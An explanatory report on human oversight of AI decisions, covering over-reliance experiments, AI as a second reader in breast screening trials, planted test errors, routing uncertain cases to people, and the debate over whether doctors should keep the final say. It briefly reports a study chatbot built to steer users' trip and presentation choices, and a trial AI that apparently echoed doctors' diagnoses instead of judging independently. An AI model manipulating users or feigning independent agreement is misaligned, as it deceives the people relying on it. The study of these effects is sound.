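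Few participants simply obeyed the AI. In the first experiment, only 25 of the 150 endorsed its wrong estimate, but another 67 chose a "medium" probability of guilt, between what the evidence supported and what the AI estimated. The form may have contributed to this, because participants had to confirm or modify the AI's assessment. If they had been asked to keep or change their own judgment instead, that judgment would have been the default.

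In the heart-sound trial, too, judging first did not protect physicians from a failing AI. Judging first requires a full assessment of every case, which is a lot of work for such an uncertain benefit. But it leaves a record of what the reviewer thought without help, which an organisation can use to check whether the machine is making the reviewer's decisions worse.

Lighter interventions have had some success. In the two studies in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, with 264 and 210 people, partial explanations reduced over-reliance when participants looked for the shortest path through a network or corrected short texts. In *AI Watchdog* (2026), 150 people planned a trip and a work presentation with a chatbot that tried to steer their choices. Those without protection went along with it 71.7 per cent of the time. A warning at the moment of steering cut this to 53.7 per cent.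 People who also had to write a reply to the warning did not do detectably better than those without protection. Each group had only 30 members, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Even so, the result gives managers a reason to test whether a compulsory comment box makes people think before relying on one.

### A second reader

Agudo and colleagues suggest reversing the roles, so that a person decides, the machine gives a second opinion and a third party considers any disagreement. Breast screening in much of Europe already has a similar structure. Two radiologists read each mammogram, and a discussion or a third reader settles disagreements.

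The second reader has to form a separate opinion. In a flight simulation that Linda Skitka and colleagues described in 2000, two-person crews who watched the same displays together followed wrong automated advice as often as people working alone, and missed as many events that the automation had not flagged.

Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2023) tested an AI as one of the two readers at a Stockholm hospital. Two radiologists and the AI each assessed mammograms from 55,581 women, and radiologists then discussed every case that any of the three had flagged. One radiologist and the AI together found 261 cancers, compared with 250 for the two radiologists.

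Radiologists can override the AI during that discussion. A later analysis of the Stockholm data found that they recalled a smaller share of the women flagged only by the AI than of those flagged only by one radiologist. Among the women they recalled, however, cancer was more common in those flagged by the AI. The radiologists may have been too quick to dismiss the AI's flags. But we would also expect a higher cancer rate if they recalled only the most suspicious of its cases, so the comparison does not show whether the dismissals were mistakes.

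Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) studied an AI among 463,094 women in Germany's national breast screening programme. The AI labelled more than half of all examinations as normal before a radiologist read them. It also had a "safety net" alert, which prompted radiologists to look again if they had called a mammogram normal but the AI had found it highly suspicious. The alert appeared in 3,959 cases, about 1.5 per cent of those read with AI. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, and 204 of those women turned out to have cancer. The second radiologist might have caught some of these cancers anyway. Radiologists found more cancers with AI (6.7 per 1,000 women, against 5.7 without it) and did not recall more women, but they chose when to use it, so the study was not a randomised trial.

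In this arrangement, radiologists override an alert by keeping to their own judgment, which they did in 73 per cent of cases. Because alerts were rare, they had time to take each one seriously. The study cannot show how many of the dismissed alerts were right, since most of the women concerned had no further tests.

### MASAI: choosing who gets two readers

The Swedish MASAI trial of almost 106,000 women used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each mammogram. The software gave every mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The radiologists could see the scores, and the software marked suspicious areas on the higher-risk images.

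In January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the trial's main result in the *Lancet*, on cancers that came to light between screening rounds.

| | With AI | Two readers without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers found between rounds, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers that screening found | 80.5% | 73.8% |
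| Women without cancer whom screening correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to check whether AI made cancers between screening rounds much more common, and found that it did not. The slight drop in these cancers could be due to chance. Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but only about 0.2 fewer per 1,000 appeared between rounds, so many of the extra cancers would probably have stayed hidden until at least the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm.

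This is the strongest evidence that a hospital can reduce reviewers' work without worsening results. It is much weaker evidence about overrides, because the trial tested the scores, the marks and the smaller number of readers together. The trial had no group of women whose mammograms the AI assessed alone, so the comparison cannot show whether radiologists improved on its judgments. If a radiologist wrongly dismissed one mark and rightly dismissed another, those decisions would have affected these totals only indirectly. The trial also used one AI system in one country, with well-established procedures for settling disagreements.

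An insurer could copy the idea by having a second doctor read only the refusals that a model scores as most doubtful. To test it properly, the insurer would need to follow up the patients whose refusals only one doctor had read, as the Swedish researchers did when they tracked cancers diagnosed between screening rounds.

### Planted errors that keep people alert

Airports plant false threats to keep security staff alert and to measure their performance. The technique, called threat image projection, inserts a picture of a gun or bomb into the X-ray of a real passenger's bag. A screener who sees it presses a button and then gets a message that it was a test.

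The reasoning is that people miss things they rarely encounter. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had volunteers search for tools in laboratory images. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 per cent when one in 100 did. In later experiments with simulated baggage, Wolfe and others found that short bursts of frequent targets, with feedback, reduced misses afterwards. The bursts mainly made people more willing to report a threat, so false alarms also rose.

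Radiologists show a similar pattern. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped test mammograms into a hospital's normal screening work, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30 per cent of the cancers. When radiologists read the same images in a session where half showed cancer, they missed 12 per cent. The study measured the effect of rarity and did not test whether planting cases improves detection. No clinical trial seems to have tested whether planted AI errors make doctors better at catching real ones.

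In an experiment with a simulated control system, Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) let some participants experience failures of a diagnostic aid during training. Those participants later checked more of the evidence before accepting the aid's advice. The experiment had only 24 participants, too few to show reliably whether those who had experienced failures also followed fewer wrong diagnoses.

Whether to plant errors depends on how much harm a false alarm does. At an airport it usually means opening a bag, but for Ruth, the imaginary loan reviewer, it means reversing a correct decision. If planted errors only lowered her threshold for overriding, so that she caught 75 per cent of the better software's mistakes instead of 50, planting them would be worthwhile only if a missed error were at least about 23 times as bad as a false override.

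### Sending uncertain cases to people

Ruth could do more good if she reviewed only the software's low-confidence decisions. Suppose the software decides 1,000 applications a day and gives each decision a confidence score, and the bank sends Ruth those below 90 per cent. As before, she corrects half of the wrong decisions she sees and overturns 5 per cent of the correct ones.

| Software's confidence | Cases | Errors without review | Errors if Ruth reviews them |
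|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 800 | 16 | about 47 |
| Below 90% | 200 | 50 | about 33 |
| Total | 1,000 | 66 | about 80 |

If she reviews every case, total errors rise from 66 to 80, because she adds more errors among the confident cases than she removes. If she reviews only the 200 uncertain cases, errors fall to about 49, and she does a fifth of the work.

The method fails when the software is wrong but highly confident. For example, delivery riders might start to apply in large numbers, and the model might misread their irregular pay while remaining more than 90 per cent confident. If it wrongly refused 40 of them a day, the final number of errors would rise from 49 to about 89. Ruth's queue would look the same as before because none of the riders would be in it.

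The bank can guard against this by also giving her a random 5 per cent of the confident cases, or 40 files a day. Over a five-day week, those files would contain about 14 errors instead of the four the bank would normally expect. Ruth would miss some of them, and checking a sample would not help most of the riders directly. But a careful re-review of the sample would show that the model had a problem.

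Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2023) developed a more flexible version, which learns from past cases when to rely on the AI and when to defer to a clinician. On records from British breast screening, it cut false alarms by 25 per cent without missing more cancers, and reduced clinicians' workload by about two-thirds. This was a simulation using decisions doctors had already made. In a working clinic, doctors would know that a case was difficult for the AI, which might change how they read it.

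Referral also relies on people judging uncertain cases better than the software does. In the car-loan experiment, people did worse than software on risky and complex loans. A lender should therefore compare the two on uncertain cases before sending those cases to staff.

### Changing the job

The remaining measures concern how an organisation treats its reviewers. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, list many of them, including compulsory breaks, rotation between tasks, regular practice without AI and an end to output targets that discourage scrutiny. They also want reviewers who do not benefit from approval. They base these proposals on research into attention and automation, but did not test the measures.

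| Change | Closest evidence | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Equal effort to accept and reject | The compulsory reply to chatbot warnings, which had no detectable benefit | Whether it increases correct overrides more than false ones |
| Protected time | A countdown made pathologists' mistaken reversals larger | How much extra time is worth paying for |
| A second opinion | Large studies of breast screening | Whether it works as well for loans and insurance claims |
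| Protection for staff who disagree | Experiments on accountability | Whether it changes overrides in a real workplace |
| Power to suspend the system | Accounts of failures such as Knight Capital's | Whether staff would use it in time, and how often wrongly |

*Equal effort* would remove the imbalance in the British immigration tool, where officials had to write an explanation only when they rejected a recommendation. If an explanation takes five minutes, explaining all 60 of an official's daily decisions would take five hours. The Home Office could instead have the software choose 12 cases at random and require an explanation only in those, whichever way the official decides. That would take an hour a day.

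The explanation also needs to be specific. Lumbroso (2026), in *Cybernetic and Epistemic*, proposes that each important decision should include the condition that would have reversed it. A loan officer might write that she confirmed a refusal because the payslip shows €900 a month, and that she would have approved it at €1,400. A colleague can check that reason against the file, unlike "I agree with the score". Lumbroso illustrates the idea with software projects and does not claim to have tested it in a controlled experiment.

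Protected time for review helps only if reviewers use it to check the system's output. *Check the box!*, a study of AI-assisted recruitment, found that how thoroughly people verified the system's assessments affected the quality of their decisions. If a manager allots ten minutes per file but still ranks reviewers by the number they finish, they are under pressure to spend less than ten minutes.

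*Protection for staff who disagree* has some indirect support. In another flight simulation from 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick told participants in advance what they would be held accountable for. Those accountable for their overall performance or for accurate decisions made fewer errors of automation bias than those accountable for neither. This suggests that employers should judge reviewers by whether their decisions are right, including decisions to accept the output. It does not show that a promise of protection would have changed how the Polish counsellors behaved, since their managers discouraged overrides.

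*Power to suspend* an automated system requires another way to handle its work. If an insurer's software proposes 2,400 refusals a day and only ten doctors are available, a nominal right to switch it off is close to what Sterz and colleagues call a pseudo-option. The insurer can make that right usable by deciding beforehand which cases can wait, which it will pay without review and who will handle the rest. It also needs a rule, which Knight Capital lacked, for stopping the system before anyone knows what has gone wrong.

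### Three months of checking an AI tutor

Few studies follow reviewers long enough to see how the work wears on them. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) followed eight tutors on a university statistics course for three months. An AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises, and each tutor had to read at least five of its conversations a week and comment on its behaviour. The tutors had enough freedom and a manageable workload, but they found the task repetitive and could not tell whether their comments made any difference.

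In week nine, the researchers changed the interface to let tutors filter conversations, save them for later, share them with each other, receive feedback on their comments and send messages to students. The researchers also used the tutors' earlier comments to revise the AI's instructions, so that it gave shorter explanations and hints that revealed less of the answer.

The tutors most valued the filter, which let them pick more interesting conversations, and the chance to share cases with colleagues. Their ratings of their own mastery of the task rose in all but one case. But they remained unsure whether their comments mattered, presumably in part because the AI's instructions had changed only once. They used the new interface for only about three weeks, and there was no comparison group. The researchers did not measure how many of the AI's mistakes the tutors caught, so the study is evidence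 only about whether the changes made the work more bearable. The filter might reduce accuracy if people use it to avoid dull conversations that contain errors.

The tutors also disagreed about what the AI should do. One noticed that he had criticised something in one conversation and wanted the opposite in another. Faas and colleagues argue that an interface can reveal such disagreements and help people discuss them, but someone in the organisation still has to decide what counts as a good answer. An insurer that asks its doctors to catch wrong refusals likewise has to decide what makes a refusal wrong.

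## Whether a human should keep the final say

Second readers, planted errors and better interfaces are meant to help a person who has the last word, but some critics doubt that a person should have it. A group including a prominent bioethicist and a technology investor argues that medical AI will soon be so good that human corrections will make its results worse. Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, is more worried about bad software, and argues that a human reviewer gives agencies an excuse to use it.

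### When correction makes results worse

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues claim that large language models already match or beat doctors at five mental tasks: drawing out information from patients, listing possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They say the gap will probably widen, because AI is improving quickly and doctors who rely on it may lose skill. Once AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone, they argue, it is also better than the two together, so a doctor whose job is to correct the AI is "likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance".

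Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) describes the main comparisons that the essay cites.

| System and task | AI | Doctors | Weakness of the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's AMIE, 159 simulated consultations | 97% rated favourably for drawing out the patient's complaint | 50% | No real patients |
| OpenAI's o3, complex past cases | Right diagnosis first in 60% of 377 cases | 15.9% of 302 of those cases | Doctors saw only some of the cases |
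| Microsoft's Diagnostic Orchestrator, 56 difficult cases | Right about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | – | Doctors had no colleagues, textbooks or internet |
| Voice assistant that adjusts insulin | Best dose after a median of 15 days | More than 56 days | One narrow task with a clear target |

The language models in these studies are older than today's best, so the results may understate what AI can do. But the studies compared AI with doctors working without it, so they do not show what happens when a doctor reviews the AI's answer, which is the practice the essay proposes ending.

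Emanuel and his co-authors rely on a 2024 meta-analysis and a second review, which covered 52 clinical studies and found that doctors with AI did no better than AI alone. They attribute this to loss of skill and to algorithm aversion, which they say is strongest among highly trained experts. They also cite chess, where programs had surpassed even the best teams of humans and computers by 2017. The analogy is weaker than it looks, because a chess program has complete information about the board, while a medical AI may lack relevant facts, such as that a patient has stopped taking her tablets.

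The essay acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulations and that a few recent studies still found doctors as good as AI or better. It predicts that autonomous AI will be ready for some, perhaps much, medical work by 2030. Two of its four authors have a financial stake in AI. Vinod Khosla has invested in OpenAI and in Curai Health, an AI company whose chief executive is his co-author Neal Khosla. Many doctors reacted angrily to the essay, but the oncologist Vinay Prasad considers its central claim entirely possible.

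### What experiments on teams found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95 per cent of the arrangements tested, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeats the meta-analysis for generative AI, which produces text or images. AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each stage.

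| | 2024 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 74 | 420 |
| Human with AI, compared with human alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Human with AI, compared with the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |
| Results behind the last comparison | 370 | 171 |

The differences are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. In both periods, AI helped people, but the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, usually outperformed the two together.

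In the 2024 analysis, when people chose between fixed options, human-AI pairs did worse than the better of the two working alone (−0.27). On tasks such as writing, pairs seemed to do better (+0.19), though that could be due to chance. Relative skill mattered more than the type of task. Where people were better than the AI, pairs beat both (+0.46), and where the AI was better, pairs fell short of it (−0.54). In one experiment, people alone recognised 81 per cent of birds in photographs and the AI 73 per cent, but together they reached 90. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55 per cent, the AI 73 and the pair 69. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task also know better when to trust themselves.

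These figures probably exaggerate the loss slightly, because the researchers compared each pair with whichever score turned out higher, which depends partly on luck. The 2026 analysis also excludes simple predictive models, so it provides little evidence about bail or credit scores. Leaving out unusual experiments shrinks its estimate of the loss to −0.20.

In four of the seven clinical datasets that Campagner and colleagues analysed, doctors with AI did worse than AI alone. The raw counts for those four show that doctors who were right at first kept their answer against a wrong AI about 85 to 91 per cent of the time. But when they were wrong and the AI was right, they still rejected its answer in 59 to 84 per cent of cases. Campagner and colleagues describe a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. The counts fit Emanuel's explanation better, because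 these doctors readily overrode the AI, even when they were wrong.

A better procedure can close much of the gap between doctors using AI and the AI alone. In the 2024 trial by Goh and others, GPT-4 alone scored far higher than doctors who used it. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, gave 70 doctors a version of GPT-4 that assessed each case itself, listed where it and the doctor disagreed and criticised both sets of diagnoses. Doctors scored 85 per cent if they saw the AI's assessment first and 82 per cent if they gave their own first, compared with 75 per cent using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 87 per cent, not significantly higher than the doctors who used it.

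The trial also exposed a problem with using AI as a second opinion. In the 58 cases the researchers checked, the AI's supposedly independent list contained all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 3 per cent of the time when the AI went first, but 48 per cent of the time when the doctor did. The AI had apparently used the doctor's diagnoses, so its agreement was weaker evidence that the doctor was right than it seemed. Hospitals could avoid this by having the AI produce its own answer before it is shown the doctor's.

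Human and AI judgments can be combined without giving one doctor a veto. Analytica-world's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes research led by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, which found that groups of humans and AI systems together diagnosed best. Doctors can therefore add useful information even where letting any one of them overrule the AI would reduce accuracy.

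Nearly all of this research measures the quality of answers, not patients' health. *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* gives the example of a randomised trial in Kenyan clinics, where AI support improved the recording of diagnoses and treatment plans but did not reduce treatment failures. The trial shows that better performance on a medical task need not improve patients' health. It tested AI only as an assistant, so it doesn't show that AI alone would fail.

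The essay's claim is plausible for decisions where AI is clearly better and the doctor has no information that the AI lacks. Under the break-even formula, a doctor reviewing an AI that errs in 4 per cent of cases improves on its accuracy only if they are more than 24 times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. Few doctors could do that from the same notes, though some could after examining the patient.

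### Oversight as an excuse

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2022) examined 41 documents, mostly laws and bills, that call for people to oversee public-sector algorithms. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that staff keep their discretion, and some require "meaningful" oversight. He argues that an agency can satisfy a restriction on fully automated decisions by adding a reviewer in name only, and that people with real discretion usually override the wrong cases. He acknowledges the Allegheny child protection hotline as an exception.

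His larger complaint is that the promise of human review reassures legislators and the public. An agency can then adopt a tool without having to defend it. If something goes wrong, the agency can blame the employee who was supposed to catch the error.

In Detroit, police arrested an innocent man after face recognition software wrongly matched him to a suspect. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. An officer who rejected every match would have been right more often than the software. The decision to use the software at all needed the most scrutiny, and the investigators had not made that decision.

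Doctors have begun to make the same complaint. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) describes a specialist who thinks a thyroid lump is a harmless cyst, while an AI tool flags it as probable cancer. Accepting the flag may lead to needless treatment. If she rejects it, she has to document her reasons and reassure the patient, and she may face a lawsuit if the AI was right. The developer is responsible for the tool's accuracy, but the specialist does the extra work and carries much of the risk.

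Green wants to move the burden from the employee to the institution, in two stages. Before adopting an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify it in writing. The justification would cover:

- whether the use is unacceptable however accurate the tool is, as many critics say of police face recognition
- how much the decision depends on individual discretion
- whether rigorous, open tests show that the tool is accurate and fair enough for what is at stake
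- what evidence shows that the planned human oversight works.

The agency would have to publish the document and could not use the tool until it passed a public review. Green would let the software decide mostly or entirely by itself when a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide without the algorithm when it is untrustworthy and the decision needs a lot of discretion. In mixed cases, people should mainly decide, using the algorithm only as far as research shows that it helps.

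Under this scheme, Poland's employment ministry would have had to show, before it scored anyone, that counsellors could correct a bad profile in a five-minute interview. It would have been much better to find out then than five years later. But approval before launch can't catch a tool that deteriorates afterwards, so an agency would need to repeat the tests. The delay also does harm if the people now making the decisions do it badly. Green points out that rejecting an algorithm need not mean leaving the old system unchanged, though an agency whose proposed reform has just been rejected may still keep it as it is.

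### What average accuracy leaves out

Even if software makes fewer mistakes than people, there are serious reasons to keep people involved. Not all of these reasons require someone to approve every decision.

One reason for a human to keep the final say is that a model's mistakes, even if rare, may be repeated in every hospital that uses it, whereas different doctors make different mistakes. Suppose a model reads 10,000 scans a day, and an update makes it miss a kind of tumour that appears in one scan in 1,000. It now misses ten tumours a day, though its overall accuracy has fallen by only 0.1 percentage points. If radiologists read every scan and caught half of these tumours, they would help five people a day. If they read only a random 2 per cent of scans, they would encounter one missed tumour every five days on average, by which time the model would have missed 50.

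Random checks are therefore slow to expose rare failures. Hospitals can do better by testing every update on stored scans with known tumours, but this catches only failures that somebody thought to test for. Having a person read every scan is not dependable either, because people can miss even a drastic decline in performance, as many did in the heart-sound experiment. The main safeguards against shared failures are testing, sampling and someone with the power to suspend the system. Shared failures justify having a person review every case only if an error would do grave, permanent harm and tests show that reviewers can spot such errors.

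Another reason is that a person may know facts outside the data. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should ignore the prediction. Researchers call such exceptions "broken leg" cases. But the person with the decisive fact is often the applicant or patient. A bank can ask refused applicants what is missing from its records, and a loan officer then needs to review only the files of those who name something relevant.

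Mercy, such as the leniency Virginia judges showed young defendants, isn't a prediction. Someone must consider it whenever a defendant is sentenced, even when nobody asks for it. Software could reduce young defendants' sentences by a fixed amount, but legislators would then have decided on mercy for the whole group in advance.

*Consent* is a reason to give the override to the patient. John Whyte, head of the American Medical Association, asked in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them. Many people would not, and they should be able to see a doctor even if the software is better. Others may prefer the software, especially if they would otherwise wait six months. Respecting consent means telling patients what is making the decision and offering them a real choice. It does not require a doctor to approve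 every answer for patients who chose the AI.

Finally, people may be owed *a hearing and someone who answers for the decision*. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the judge or doctor using the system, when it also matters whether the person affected can understand, question and reshape the decision. A more accurate score does not make up for denying a defendant the chance to speak. *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* adds that software "cannot bear responsibility".

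A hearing has to take place before a decision takes away someone's freedom or urgent treatment. For most other decisions, it can take place afterwards if it is quick and the person in charge can change the result. Appeals protect only those who use them, and few patients appeal when an insurer refuses a claim, so an institution that relies on appeals also needs to audit cases where nobody complained. Somebody must answer for the system as a whole, and a named executive who chose the software can do that more honestly than a doctor who had 1.2 seconds to sign.

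### Software that already acts alone

Medicine has a few examples of software that decides without a doctor. In 2018, American regulators authorised a system that checks photographs of diabetic patients' eyes for signs of disease. It gives a result without a specialist reading the images, but refers patients who test positive to a specialist.

A newer pilot goes further by letting software prescribe. In January 2026, Utah announced that the company Doctronic could use a chatbot to renew prescriptions for a set list of common drugs, excluding riskier ones such as those for pain and attention disorders. Doctors were to check the first 250 renewals in each class of drug before the software acted alone, and the software had to pass uncertain cases to a doctor. STAT's *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* warns that medicine is unprepared for such systems, because the usual approach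 assumes that a person checks the AI's output.

Renewals are a sensible place to start, since a doctor has already chosen the drug. But having doctors check 250 renewals can rule out only fairly common errors. If they found no dangerous ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2 per cent. Referring uncertain cases also won't help a patient whose kidneys have begun to fail if the chatbot never asks about kidney problems. Continued random checks would be more informative than a single test at the start.

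Payment and legal rules hinder wider use of automated care without a clinician. The medical information service epocrates notes that American payment rules have no category for such care, and that regulation and liability rules are written for systems with a human supervisor. A hospital may therefore keep a doctor in the process to get paid, whether or not she improves the decision.

### A scan, a loan and a bail decision

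The best arrangement depends on who can see a mistake and whether anyone can still undo it.

| | A person decides with advice | Software decides and a person hears appeals | Software decides some kinds of case alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breast scan | Well tested, but spends radiologists' time on easy images | A woman cannot appeal against a missed tumour she does not know about | Software clears the safest images and radiologists read the rest |
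| Loan | Helps if the officer can learn something new | Works if the bank gives usable reasons and responds quickly | Software approves clear cases and officers handle unusual ones |
| Bail | A judge hears the defendant before detaining him | The defendant waits in jail for his appeal | Software can release people, but only a judge can detain them |

For the scan, dividing the work looks most promising. *Third annual transplant AI symposium* summarises a study of 227 radiologists by Pranav Rajpurkar's team at Harvard. An AI told abnormal chest X-rays from normal ones better than 78 per cent of them did, but seeing its output did not improve their average accuracy because they gave it too little weight. Rajpurkar proposes that the AI read the cases it is confident about and radiologists read the rest, seeing its advice only when they are unsure. The 2026 meta-analysis also found better results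 where people and AI did separate parts of a task, though this is only a correlation.

Suppose a screening programme takes 10,000 mammograms and its software clears the 6,000 it rates as lowest risk, two of which show cancer. Reading those 6,000 at a minute each would take radiologists 100 hours. If they caught one of the two cancers and wrongly recalled 0.5 per cent of the healthy women, they would help one woman and alarm about 30. The programme might find more cancers by spending those hours on the other 4,000. Letting software clear mammograms alone is still a proposal, because in the Swedish trial at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A programme that tried it would have to follow up the women whom only the software had cleared.

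Software can reasonably decide ordinary consumer loans, with a right to human review. A wrong refusal does harm, but the bank can usually reverse it, and the applicant knows about the refusal. The review should take days at most, since a family could lose the house it hopes to buy while waiting for a mortgage. The bank should also re-examine a random sample of refusals. For a small business with few records, it is better to have a loan officer decide from the start, because she may learn things in conversation that the model cannot.

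Bail is the clearest case for a human decision, because nobody can give back a week in jail and the defendant may lose his job before an appeal. But that argument applies only to detention. A court could let a tool release low-risk defendants automatically, unless a prosecutor asks for a hearing, and require a judge to hear everyone else. In the Utah bail trial, where judges usually set cash bail despite a recommendation to release, this rule would have sent many more people home. Whether that would be an improvement depends partly on how many of them would have been arrested again, and partly on how many needless days in jail the public would accept to prevent one such arrest. Legislators should decide the second question, and they would also have to answer for the tool.
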